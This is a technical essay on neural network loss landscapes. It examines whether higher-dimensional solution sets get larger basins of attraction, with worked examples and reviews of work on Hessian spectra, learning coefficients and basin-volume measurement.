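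His third objection was that many training sets impose more constraints than the network has weights, in which case the submersion theorem cannot apply. The solution set can still have positive dimension, but N − k no longer gives that dimension. In the two-layer networks of *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, h spare hidden units give every flat piece of the solution set at least h dimensions, even with infinitely many data points.

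Hebbar largely accepted the criticism, saying, "I don't think my original post held up well." He agreed that the written part of the post contained no non-trivial fact about networks and described it as groundwork for a claim about ReLU networks that he had presented in a video. He no longer believed that the precise form of that claim was relevant to practical networks. He thought an approximate version, with something like a small determinant in place of low rank, could be salvaged but was "of dubious value". He also said that he should have restricted the argument from the beginning to networks with more weights than constraints.

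The upper limit on dimension and the exact count for ReLU networks in regions of constant rank still hold. But neither is enough to infer basin size from dimension, because both describe only the solutions and their immediate surroundings.

### What a count of near-zero eigenvalues can show

At a perfect fit under squared error, the number of zero eigenvalues of the Hessian is an upper limit on the dimension of the solution set. The two are equal if the Jacobian has full rank, if its rank is constant nearby, or if known symmetries provide as many independent directions as there are zero eigenvalues. In other cases, some constraints may appear only in higher derivatives, which the Hessian does not include. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) compares the rank of the Hessian with twice the local learning coefficient, a measure of how quickly the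 volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold falls. In the experiments, the rank never exceeded this value. The rank was lower at one of the solutions tested in reduced-rank regression, which fits a matrix as a product of two thinner ones, because the Hessian leaves out terms above second order.

Computed Hessian eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so counting the zeros requires choosing a threshold. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) describes a case where this choice makes a large difference. The paper studies a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, for a total of 460 weights, which are set to reproduce a target network exactly. If the network has no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix can be inserted between the layers together with its inverse without changing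 the output. This symmetry gives 400 zero eigenvalues, and the other 60 are positive.

They then introduced the nonlinearity gradually by shrinking the slope for negative inputs from 1 to 1 − ε, which gives an ordinary ReLU at ε = 1. Most of the zero eigenvalues grew in proportion to ε². Only 20 stayed at zero, one for each hidden unit, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number still leaves the network's output unchanged. At ε = 1, a gap separated 63 large eigenvalues from 397 small ones. A threshold placed in that gap would count 397 flat directions, although the solution set has only 20 dimensions at ε = 1.

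The same rescaling also changes the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues without changing what the network computes or the rank of its Jacobian. A fixed threshold can therefore give different counts for two equivalent settings of the weights.

Numerical precision also limits how accurately zero eigenvalues can be counted. *HessFormer* (2025), which estimates Hessian spectra for very large networks, reports many eigenvalues near 10⁻⁶ and raises the question of whether they are really zero. 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 10⁻⁷, so rounding errors can approach 10⁻⁶ when the largest eigenvalues are around 10. The method also approximates the distribution of eigenvalues without computing each one, so it cannot give an exact count.

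Stopping training before it converges can cause the opposite mistake, making a flat direction appear curved. Suppose training of the two-weight network stops at u = v ≈ 0.995, where uv = 0.99. The loss is only 0.00005, but the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 1.97 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.001, we would count no flat directions, although the solution set is a curve. If training instead stops at uv = 1.01 with u = v, the smaller eigenvalue is −0.01. This distortion comes from the error term in the Hessian and is proportional to the error. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it can be negligible while the distortion is still large enough to change the count.

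Computing the rank of the Jacobian directly avoids this distortion. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues build the matrix one row at a time by backpropagation, then find its rank. At uv = 0.99, the Jacobian is about (0.995, 0.995), which correctly gives rank 1 and one flat direction. This method also loses less precision. The Jacobian's singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and the Hessian squares them, so a singular value of 10⁻⁴ becomes an eigenvalue of order 10⁻⁸. Computing the rank still requires a threshold below which singular values count as zero, and where solution surfaces cross, even the exact rank gives only an upper limit on the dimension.

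## Why the largest dimension need not have the largest basin

Among solution sets with ordinary curvature, the one with the most dimensions has by far the most low-loss volume, which is the volume of the weights whose loss is below a small threshold. A basin is a different region, and its size depends on the loss far from any solution, so the set with the most dimensions need not have the largest basin.

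### Low-loss volume and codimension

If a smooth solution set has codimension c and the loss curves upwards in all c directions perpendicular to it, then the loss near the set is approximately ½Σᵢhᵢtᵢ², where the tᵢ are distances from the set along c perpendicular directions and the hᵢ are the positive eigenvalues of the Hessian. The loss is below ε inside an ellipsoid with half-widths √(2ε/hᵢ). Each of the c half-widths is proportional to √ε, so the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to ε^(c/2). Adding up these ellipsoids along the set gives a low-loss volume of about Aε^(c/2), where A is larger if the set is more extensive or the loss curves upwards less sharply.

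For small ε, the exponent affects the low-loss volume more than A does. Even if A is a million times larger for a set of codimension 12 than for one of codimension 10, the set of codimension 10 has more low-loss volume once ε is below one millionth.

Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, proved a version of this for probability distributions with density proportional to exp(−nL). As n grows, the distribution concentrates on the global minima. If these form a finite number of smooth, bounded sets and the loss meets some regularity conditions, only the sets of the highest dimension keep any probability in the limit. On those sets, the limiting density is higher where the loss rises more slowly in the perpendicular directions. Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022), in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*, showed that the average distance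 probability must move to reach the limit is at most a constant divided by √n.

The theorem by Hasenpflug and colleagues is restrictive for neural networks because it requires the solution sets to be bounded and separate, with positive curvature in every perpendicular direction. The curve uv = 1 from the two-weight network is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it, even if a Gaussian weighting makes its low-loss volume finite.

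### Singular solutions and the learning coefficient

The exponent c/2 can also fail where the walls are flatter than quadratic or solution surfaces cross. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, to handle these cases. It replaces c/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient. For small ε, the low-loss volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ A ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(q−1),

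where q is a whole number called the multiplicity. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives an equivalent definition: as ε tends to zero, the logarithm of V(aε)/V(ε) to base a tends to λ.

To calculate the learning coefficient λ, one looks for new coordinates u₁, u₂, … in which the loss is a product of even powers uⱼ^(2aⱼ). The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a product of powers |uⱼ|^bⱼ. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) explains that, by a theorem of Hironaka, such coordinates exist for any analytic loss, though covering all the solutions may take several sets of them. Then λ is the smallest value of (bⱼ + 1)/(2aⱼ) across these sets, and q is the largest number of coordinates in a single set that attain it.

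For example, the constraint x² + y² = 0 has squared error (x² + y²)². Setting x = u and y = uv turns this into u⁴(1 + v²)², and the area element becomes |u| du dv. The factor (1 + v²)² is never zero, so it does not affect the exponent. The coordinate u has a = 2 and b = 1, so λ = 2/4 = 1/2, whereas c/2 would be 1 because the solution is an isolated point.

The table compares several losses on the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1:

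| Loss | Solution set | c/2 | λ | Area with loss below ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | A line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4ε^(1/2) |
| x² + y² | A point | 1 | 1 | πε |
| x²y² | Two crossing lines | 1/2 | 1/2 | ε^(1/2)(4 + 2 log 1/ε) |
| x⁴ | A line | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4ε^(1/4) |
| (x² + y²)² | A point | 1 | 1/2 | πε^(1/2) |
| (x² + y²)⁴ | A point | 1 | 1/4 | πε^(1/4) |

The point in the last row has more low-loss volume than the line in the first, about 79 times as much at ε = 10⁻⁸. So even for low-loss volume, the solution set with the highest dimension is sure to have the most only if the loss rises quadratically away from the solution sets.

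The coefficient can also vary within one solution set. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) notes that the coefficient of the whole set is the smallest one at any of its points. For the loss x²y⁴, the coefficient λ is 1/2 on the line x = 0, except at the origin, and 1/4 on the line y = 0. Most of the low-loss volume therefore lies near y = 0, although both lines are one-dimensional.

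### What this implies for Bayesian sampling

Bayesian learning starts with a prior distribution over the weights and gives more probability to weights that predict the data well. The result is the posterior distribution. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states Watanabe's formula for n data points:

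F = nL + λ log n − (q − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

Here L is the average loss on the data at the best weights in the region. Suppose two regions fit equally well, and their sets of minima have codimension 10 and 12, with the loss rising quadratically away from each set. Their coefficients λ are then 5 and 6, and with 1,000 data points the λ log n term favours the first region by a factor of 1,000.

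A lower coefficient can compensate for a worse fit. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, explained to Filan that a loss equal locally to a sum of ten squares has coefficient 5, while a sum of eight has coefficient 4. By the formula, the region with eight squares has the higher posterior probability as long as its loss is higher by less than (log n)/n, ignoring the bounded remainder. This margin is about 0.007 for 1,000 data points and 0.0009 for 10,000, so the more probable region can change as data accumulate.

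The theory uses the average loss over all possible data, whereas the solution sets above depend on a fixed training set. A similar result holds for a fixed loss L when weights are sampled with density proportional to exp(−L/T) at a low temperature T. De Bortoli and Desolneux (2022), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, study the limit as T approaches zero and apply it to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise to every step. After enough steps, this method approximately samples from that density, regardless of its starting weights.

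The end point of gradient flow, by contrast, depends on the start. The two-weight network shows this difference in where weights end up within a single solution set. When starting weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian, about 59 per cent of those that reach the positive branch end on the arc between (0.786, 1.272) and (1.272, 0.786). Among untrained weights drawn from the same Gaussian, about 40 per cent of those on the positive side with extremely low loss lie near that arc. Murfet warned that applying Bayesian predictions to SGD training is not theoretically justified, although experiments can test whether the two behave alike.

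### Why every attracting set has a full-dimensional basin

*Broad Basins and Data Compression* predicts that solution sets with more dimensions will have basins with more dimensions. But any set that attracts all nearby starting points has a basin with the full dimension N, even if the set is a single point. The post includes a picture of a one-dimensional set with a two-dimensional basin.

*Solution manifold and Its Statistical Applications* (Chen, 2020) proves that if a set is defined by smooth, independent constraints, gradient flow from anywhere within a certain distance of the set converges to it. The guaranteed distance depends on how strongly the constraints respond to changes in the weights, on bounds on their derivatives and on the total number of weights. The formula has no separate factor for the dimension of the set. In one illustration, Chen runs gradient descent from 1,000 points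 spread over a square whose coordinates are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. The points move to the curve of Gaussians that have probability one half between −5 and 2.

Inconsistent terminology makes the distinction easy to miss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses "basin volume" for the region reachable from a minimum along straight lines before the loss exceeds a threshold. This is a kind of low-loss volume, and it may be much smaller than the set of starting weights from which training reaches the minimum.

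### A line and a point

A two-weight example, constructed here as an illustration, shows how far basin share and low-loss volume can diverge. Let the solutions be the line x = 0 and the point (1, 0), and let the loss be half the squared distance to whichever is nearer:

L(x, y) = ½ min{x², (x − 1)² + y²}.

Gradient flow moves straight towards the nearer solution set. A start is nearer to the point if (x − 1)² + y² is less than x², which simplifies to x > (1 + y²)/2, so the boundary is a parabola. A path that starts inside the parabola stays inside until it reaches the point. A path that starts outside moves horizontally to the line without crossing the parabola. Starts exactly on the parabola have probability zero.

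Suppose the starts are uniform on the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The part of the square inside the parabola has area ∫(1 − y²)/2 dy = 2/3, taken from y = −1 to y = 1. Since the square has area 4, the point receives 1/6 of the starts. Moving the square one unit to the right increases the area inside the parabola to 8/3, so the point then receives 2/3 of the starts:

| Uniform starts on | Share of starts that reach the point | Point's share of the area within 0.01 of a solution |
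|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 | 1/6 | 0.4% |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 | 2/3 | 1.5% |

In the second row, the strip beside the line has an area of 0.02 and the disc around the point has an area of about 0.0003, yet most starts go to the point. A distance smaller than 0.01 would reduce the values in the last column but leave the basin shares the same.

The flow compensates for the small low-loss volume near the point by contracting patches of starts more strongly there. After time t, each start's distance to the nearer solution set has shrunk by the factor e⁻ᵗ, and its loss by e⁻²ᵗ. A patch of starts moving toward the line contracts only horizontally, so its area shrinks by e⁻ᵗ. A patch moving toward the point contracts in both directions, so its area shrinks by e⁻²ᵗ. With codimension c, the factor would be e⁻ᶜᵗ, which is the loss factor raised to the power c/2, the same power law as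 for low-loss volume. The low-loss region shrinks faster when c is larger, but the patch of starts shrinks at the same rate and stays inside it.

The argument also works without the crease along the parabola. The polynomial x²((x − 1)² + y²) is smooth, has the same solutions, and also grows quadratically near them. The boundary between its basins passes through a saddle at (1/2, 0). The basins' shares of the starts are different, but the point (1, 0) still attracts every start in some disc around it, so starts concentrated in that disc would all reach it.

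The line has an advantage when the starts are spread over a large region. If they are uniform on a square centred on the origin with sides of length 2R, about 22 per cent of them reach the point for R = 2, 14 per cent for R = 10 and 5 per cent for R = 100. Far from the origin, most places are closer to the line than to the point because the line extends infinitely in both directions. The low-loss volume inside a small box does not measure this extent.

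### Why local flatness does not determine basin size

In *Why Deep Learning Generalizes*, Badger (2022) infers the size of a minimum's basin from how flat the loss is near the minimum. He compares two minima, each with a central region where the loss stays within a small tolerance, surrounded by a slope. In one dimension, the second minimum's central region is twice as wide as the first's, but the slopes have the same width, and the second basin is 1.5 times as wide overall. If the same proportions hold in every direction, the second basin's volume in 1,000 dimensions is larger by a factor of 1.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁶.

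The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that the slopes have equal width, which makes the basin boundary move outwards whenever the centre gets wider. If the centre instead widened within a fixed boundary, the slope would become narrower and steeper, and the basin would stay the same size. Badger also observes that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so a random start almost never falls in the central region. But this means that the outer boundary determines nearly all of the basin's volume, and one can infer little about where that boundary lies from how flat the centre is.

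A commenter on *Broad Basins and Data Compression* made a similar point by comparing two holes in a floor. A narrow hole with a flat bottom can be harder to fall into than a wide hole that slopes down to a single point.

Finding a basin's boundary generally requires knowing the whole landscape, which Belabbas (2021) describes as difficult in *On gradient flows initialized near maxima*. He solves the special case where gradient flow starts at a random point very close to a given maximum. For a typical smooth function on a closed, bounded space, such as the surface of a sphere, the flow then almost always reaches one of at most two minima, however many the function has.

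Gradient flow leaves a maximum fastest in the direction in which the function curves down most sharply. Suppose the two curvatures are −2 and −1, and a start is 0.001 away from the maximum in each direction. By the time the distance in the sharper direction has grown to 1, the other is only about 0.03. Nearly all starts near the maximum therefore leave along the same line, in one direction or the other. The minima they reach depend on where those two paths lead, not on the size of the low-loss region around each minimum.

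Researchers have found the exact boundary between basins for a few networks. One is a linear network with one hidden unit, whose solutions form two branches. *Get rich quick* (2024) gives an explicit surface that separates their basins. The surface depends on the starting weights and on the function the network has to learn. The branches are mirror images with the same dimension, so comparing their dimensions could not have located the surface.

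### The advantage that dimension does provide

The intuition that solution sets with more dimensions have larger basins is partly right, although dimension does not determine basin size. A set with more dimensions imposes fewer conditions on the weights, so a random start tends to be closer to satisfying all of them. A second constructed example measures this advantage in a case where no set is favourably positioned.

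Suppose the solution sets are two flat subspaces through the origin, with codimensions 10 and 12. Suppose also that every direction perpendicular to the first subspace is at right angles to every direction perpendicular to the second, which requires at least 22 weights. The loss is again half the squared distance to the nearer set. Because the subspaces cross, they are strictly two pieces of one connected set, but the probability that a random start flows to the crossing is zero.

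If the starting weights are independent standard Gaussians, the squared distance to the first subspace is a sum of 10 squared Gaussians, and the squared distance to the second is a sum of 12. The flow reduces the smaller distance and leaves the other unchanged, so the weights end on whichever subspace was nearer at the start. They end on the second, lower-dimensional subspace whenever the sum of 12 squares is smaller than the sum of 10.

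Coin tosses give the exact probability. The sum of two squared standard Gaussians has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that occurs at a constant average rate. The two squared distances thus behave like the waiting times for the fifth event in one stream and the sixth event in another. Each new event is equally likely to come from either stream. The lower-dimensional subspace wins if its stream produces six events before the other produces five, which has the same probability as at least six heads in ten fair tosses:

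(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1024 = 386/1024 ≈ 37.7%.

The higher-dimensional subspace receives the remaining 62.3 per cent. The initialisation scale does not affect this split, because multiplying all the starting weights by the same number multiplies both distances by that number.

The two basin shares differ by a factor of less than two, a much more equal split than low-loss volume would suggest. Under the same Gaussian, a point is about 1/1,200 as likely to lie within 0.1 of the lower-dimensional subspace as within 0.1 of the other. But typical starts are more than 3 units from both subspaces. The squared distances to the two subspaces average 10 and 12, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 6.6.

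Adding a second subspace of codimension 12, with its own 12 perpendicular directions, raises the minimum number of weights to 34. The same calculation, now with three streams of events, shows that about 47 per cent of starts end on the higher-dimensional subspace and about 53 per cent on one of the two lower-dimensional ones. The higher-dimensional subspace is still the most likely single destination, but it no longer receives most of the starts. Hebbar's argument would not have counted the extra copy that causes this change. In real networks, symmetries such as swapping hidden units can supply many copies.

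The higher-dimensional set's advantage depends on how large the difference in codimension is relative to the codimensions themselves. Five extra dimensions greatly affect the volume close to a set, but in this model, with codimensions of 9,995 and 10,000, the lower-dimensional set still receives about 49 per cent of the starts. With codimensions of 1,000 and 1,200, the lower-dimensional set receives only about 1 start in 800, and it would take at least 390 copies of that set to attract half of all starts.

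## Measuring basins and low-loss volume in many dimensions

For most networks, nobody can write down the boundaries between basins, so each basin's share of starting weights has to be estimated by sampling. The simplest way is to draw random starting weights many times, train from each draw, and count how many runs end in each basin.

### Repeated starts

If k of n independent runs end in a solution set, k/n estimates its basin share. If 75 of 150 runs end there, the estimate is 50 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 42 to 58 per cent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs.

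A set that no run reaches may still attract a noticeable share of starting weights. If its share is p, all 150 runs miss it with probability (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.02. Zero hits in 150 runs therefore rule out only shares above about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For n runs with no hits the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out shares above one in a million takes about three million runs.

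Rare sets that an experiment misses can also receive many starts in total. The Good–Turing estimate of their combined share of starts is the number of sets that exactly one run reached, divided by the number of runs. If 30 sets are reached exactly once in 150 runs, the estimate is 20 per cent.

Dropping unfinished runs can also bias estimates of basin size. Suppose 60 of 100 starts flow quickly to one set and 40 flow slowly to another, and half of the slow runs have not converged when the experiment stops. Dropping those 20 runs raises the first set's apparent share from 60 to 75 per cent.

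### Which end points count as the same

Before counting end points, one needs a rule for when two of them count as the same solution. Exact symmetries are easy to account for. A network with one hidden layer of 10 hyperbolic-tangent units computes the same function if the units are reordered, or if all the weights into and out of a unit change sign. An isolated solution whose units all differ therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰ copies, or about 3.7 billion. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variances for every unit, each copy is equally likely to be reached, so 150 runs would almost never reach the same copy twice. Flipping signs to make every output weight positive, then sorting the units by increasing output weight, puts all the copies in the same form so that they can be counted as one solution.

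Distance between end points is a poor guide to which gradient searches share a basin. In *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error*, Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019) describe a method that runs many searches and groups their end points into basins by Euclidean distance. They advise against it for networks because distances become similar in high-dimensional spaces. For example, two independent standard Gaussian points in 10,000 dimensions are about 141 apart, with a standard deviation of only 1. Distant end points can also lie in the same solution set, as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) do on the curve uv = 1.

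A better test is to search for a path between two end points along which the loss stays below a small tolerance. Finding one proves that the points are connected to within that tolerance, but a failed search is only weak evidence that they are separate. If the tolerance is too large, the test can merge separate solution sets. The loss x²((x − 1)² + y²) from the previous section is zero on a line and at a separate point, but it need not exceed 1/16 along a path between them, so a tolerance of 0.07 would count them as one set.

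Grouping end points by the function they compute gives another answer. The two disconnected branches of uv = 1 compute the same function, and a single connected set can contain solutions that behave differently on new inputs. The claim about dimension requires grouping by connected set, even if we ultimately care about behaviour.

Bosman and colleagues recorded the loss and the size of the gradient along randomised descent paths. On most of their classification problems, they found a single attractor at the global optimum. But their plots leave out the distances between points, so several solution sets with zero loss would look like one. They acknowledge that the plots therefore cannot show how many distinct minima there are.

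### A random walk confined to one basin

Physicists can measure basins that random starts would practically never hit. Their standard example is a box of soft spheres, where the spheres' positions correspond to the weights, the energy to the loss, and each stable packing to a minimum. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2015), in *Turning intractable counting into sampling*, measured about 1,000 basins for each of several system sizes, from 24 to 128 spheres.

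To measure the basin B of a minimum r₀ in n dimensions, they proceed as follows:

1. Start at r₀ and propose a small random move.
2. Run a full energy minimisation from the proposed position. If it ends at r₀, the position lies in the basin and the walk may move there. Otherwise the walk stays where it is.
3. Repeat the walk with a spring that pulls it towards r₀, using a range of stiffnesses k, and record the average squared distance from r₀ for each.
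4. Combine these averages with the known volume of a very stiff spring's Gaussian well.

The last step works because of the integral

Z(k) = ∫_B exp(−k|r − r₀|²/2) dr.

Without a spring, Z(0) is the volume v of the basin. With a very stiff spring, the walk stays so close to r₀ that the boundary hardly matters, and Z(k) is almost exactly the Gaussian integral (2π/k)^(n/2). Between these extremes, the derivative of log Z(k) is minus half the average squared distance ⟨|r − r₀|²⟩ₖ, which the walk measures. Integrating from 0 to the largest stiffness K gives

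log v = (n/2) log(2π/K) + log R + ½∫₀ᴷ ⟨|r − r₀|²⟩ₖ dk.

The correction R is the fraction of draws from the stiffest Gaussian that fall inside the basin. This technique is called thermodynamic integration. A one-dimensional basin from −1 to 1, with its minimum at 0, provides a check. At a spring constant of K = 100, the Gaussian integral is about 0.251 and R is almost 1. As the spring constant rises from 0 to K, the average squared distance from the minimum falls from 1/3 to 0.01, and half the area under this curve is about 2.08. Multiplying 0.251 by e^2.08 gives about 2, the correct length.

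The method is slow because every test of a move requires a full minimisation. Measuring one basin took 10 to 300 hours, and the whole study used on the order of ten million hours of processor time. Vinutha and Frenkel (2020) shortened the test in *Numerical method for computing the free energy of glasses* by stopping each minimisation as soon as every particle had the same neighbours as in the reference minimum. This shortcut identified the right basin for the many hundreds of minima they tried it on, but it has no obvious equivalent for a network.

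Both groups also minimised with conjugate gradients for speed, so they measured the basins of that algorithm, which can differ from those of steepest descent. Vinutha and Frenkel report that the difference had no noticeable effect on their own calculations.

Random starts find large basins more often than small ones, which distorts any average over the basins found. Suppose one basin has half the total volume and 1,000 equal basins share the other half. Half of all starts reach the large basin, so the average volume of a sampled basin is about a quarter of the total, although the true average is 1/1,001 of the total. Averaging 1/v over the sampled basins, where v is a basin's volume, corrects this because it gives the number of basins divided by the total volume, which is the reciprocal of the true average. The correction depends on the rarest observations, however. Martiniani and colleagues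 therefore fitted a smooth distribution to the measured volumes before applying it, since the small basins were much more numerous than the large ones and badly undersampled.

They found that one local property, the packing's pressure, did predict basin volume. The logarithm of the volume fell almost linearly as the logarithm of the pressure rose. So a basin's size can sometimes be estimated from measurements at its minimum, but this relationship was found empirically in packings of soft spheres, and we can't assume without evidence that it holds for neural networks.

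In principle, the same procedure could measure a basin share in a network. The walk would use the initialisation distribution as its density when the spring is off, so the final integral would be the basin share. The spring could be attached to any solution with a small ball around it inside the basin, and step 2 would test whether training ends anywhere in the same solution set. But each test would be a complete training run. At 1,000 training steps per test, a walk of a million moves would need a billion training steps for each stiffness.

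### Where the volume of a basin lies

The confined walk also shows the shape of a basin. Martiniani and colleagues (2016) studied packings of 32 spheres, whose basins have 93 dimensions once the packing's overall position is fixed. They made the packings increasingly disordered by varying the sizes of the spheres.

Every basin had a spherical core around its minimum. Beyond the core, the fraction of directions that stayed inside the basin fell roughly exponentially with distance from the minimum. The basins of ordered, crystal-like packings were nearly symmetric around their minima. Those of strongly disordered packings were elongated, with longer tails and a centre of mass some way from the minimum.

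Most of the basin's volume was far from the minimum. For disordered packings, it lay at distances where only about one point in 10³⁰ belonged to the basin. A shell at that distance is so large that even this fraction of it has more volume than the basin's whole core. Sampling points on shells around the minimum and counting those inside the basin would therefore fail, because the count would be zero at the distances that contain most of the volume. The 2016 study instead ran walks with springs that pulled towards the minimum or pushed away from it, and used a statistical method to compare each walk's region with a ball of known volume in the core. The results agreed closely with thermodynamic integration.

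Such a basin need not be complicated in shape. Earlier work on small systems had described basins as branched and threadlike away from the core, but Martiniani and colleagues point out that a plain cube produces similar measurements in high dimensions. The largest ball inside a 93-dimensional cube touches every face but contains less than 10⁻⁶³ of the volume. If the cube's sides have length 1, a typical point is about 2.8 from the centre, while the nearest point on each face is 0.5 from the centre.

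Estimates of a basin's size based on the curvature at its minimum can therefore be badly wrong. Curvature describes the core, which contains almost none of the basin's volume, and small errors in extrapolating from it multiply across dimensions. If a basin extends 10 per cent further in every direction than the curvature suggests, its volume in 93 dimensions is 1.1⁹³, or about 7,000, times the estimate. In their glass model, Vinutha and Frenkel found that treating each basin as a quadratic well seriously underestimated how much its free energy changed between low and high temperature.

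### Estimating low-loss volume around a trained network

Low-loss volume takes much less computation to estimate than basin volume, because testing a point requires only evaluating the network there. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the region around a trained network that can be reached along straight lines from it without a chosen loss function exceeding a threshold. They explicitly distinguish this region from a basin.

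In most of their experiments, the cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the loss. It measures how much a network's predicted probabilities differ from those of the trained network. The region therefore contains networks that behave like the trained one, whether or not its predictions are correct. They weight the region's volume by the initialisation distribution, because some regions have infinite ordinary volume. For example, some pixels in a set of handwritten digits were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the cost.

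The basic estimator picks random directions and finds the distance r to the edge of the region in each. In N dimensions, ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ. The estimate is unbiased but almost always far too small, because a few directions with very large r contribute nearly all of the average and random draws miss them. For example, an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 10, has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.16, but its edge is only about 1.41 from the centre in a typical random direction. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 10³⁵².

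The estimate exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude with probability at most 10⁻ᵐ, so it works as a lower bound, and a larger estimate is almost certainly better. Scherlis and Belrose raised the estimate by sampling more often in directions that appeared flat, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores. Surprisingly, using the full Hessian barely helped.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability of randomly drawing weights that behave like the trained ones at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one trained normally and one "poisoned" by rewarding it for failing on a held-out set of images while still fitting the training data. The poisoned network had more volume around it for much of training, but it fell below the ordinary network after about 30,000 steps and ended with less.

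These measurements do not give the dimension of a solution set. With ordinary curvature, the volume with loss below ε around a set of codimension c should shrink as ε^(c/2), but Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent of about N/2, where N is the number of weights, as if there were no flat directions. They suggest that the KL loss or the Gaussian weighting might be responsible, but the estimator also biases the exponent towards N/2. Suppose the loss is x²/2 and a second weight, y, has no effect. Almost every random direction changes x somewhat, so the distance to the edge is proportional to √ε, and the estimated volume, which depends on the square of that distance, is proportional to ε. The true Gaussian-weighted volume is proportional to √ε. The difference comes from directions within an angle of about √ε of the flat axis, and with millions of weights, random sampling has practically no chance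 of finding directions so close to the flat ones.

The local learning coefficient λ describes how the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows with ε. If that volume is exactly proportional to ε^λ, weights drawn with density proportional to exp(−L/T) have an average excess loss of λT, so dividing the measured average by T gives λ. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with an added term that keeps it near the trained weights. Scherlis and Belrose note that this takes many passes through the data; their own method needs few samples. The coefficient can detect missing curvature that their estimate does not, but it omits the factor multiplying ε^λ, so two regions with the same coefficient can differ greatly in volume.

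### Does training follow volume?

Scherlis and Belrose separate the effect of volume from the effect of training. They measure a low-loss region's volume as its probability under the initialisation distribution. The probability that training ends in the region is this volume multiplied by the average factor by which training concentrates probability there. For two regions, the ratio of these probabilities is therefore the ratio of their volumes times the ratio of their concentration factors. Under the basin version of the volume hypothesis, the probability of ending in a region is proportional to its volume, so the ratio of concentration factors should be close to one. They also propose a weaker version, which requires only that the ratio of volumes matter more than the ratio of concentration factors.

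Both versions can fail, as the line-and-point example shows. With starts uniform on the right-hand square, the area within 0.01 of the line is 64 times the area within 0.01 of the point. But training concentrates starts 127 times more strongly around the point, so the point receives about twice as many starts as the line. This example doesn't show whether real networks behave the same way.

The early evidence was indirect. Wu and colleagues criticised earlier work for considering only small differences among good solutions, and relied on a small number of successful runs. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier with 11 gradient methods and 2 others. All 13 methods produced classifiers that generalised far better than a linear model, so Huang and colleagues attributed most of the good generalisation to the shape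 of the loss. But methods that all follow the loss downhill could share a bias unrelated to volume.

Mingard and colleagues, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), estimated how often SGD reached a particular function and compared this with the function's Bayesian probability. Their prior was the distribution of functions that randomly initialised networks compute. They concluded that the two probabilities largely agree. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), object that the approximation behind this conclusion requires infinitely wide networks. The comparison also groups outcomes by function, so even perfect agreement would not show how random starting weights divide among separate solution sets that compute the same function.

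### Guessing weights instead of training them

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient-free method, called "guess and check", that draws uniformly random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. At comparable values of a normalised loss, networks found this way had test accuracy similar to that of networks trained with SGD. The paper concludes that good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones. Bad solutions do exist. Training with a poisoned loss could make small networks fit 11 training examples and fail on five test examples, but ordinary SGD did not show this behaviour.

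Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks for each method, trained on 16 images to tell handwritten zeros from sevens. With starting weights uniform between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guessing. With a standard initialisation scale, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guessing stayed the same, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number does not change a ReLU network's classifications.

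The original starting weights were so large that any network that classified correctly already had a very small loss. Its gradients were tiny, so training effectively stopped. The apparent agreement came from comparing networks found by guessing with networks that SGD had barely trained.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing. Accuracy improved in almost every case, and the results did not differ significantly from those from ordinary starting weights. Training can still lower the cross-entropy loss of a network that makes no training errors, so such a network is not at a minimum, and training can move its weights a long way. The set of weights with no training errors is therefore neither a basin nor a small neighbourhood of a solution set.

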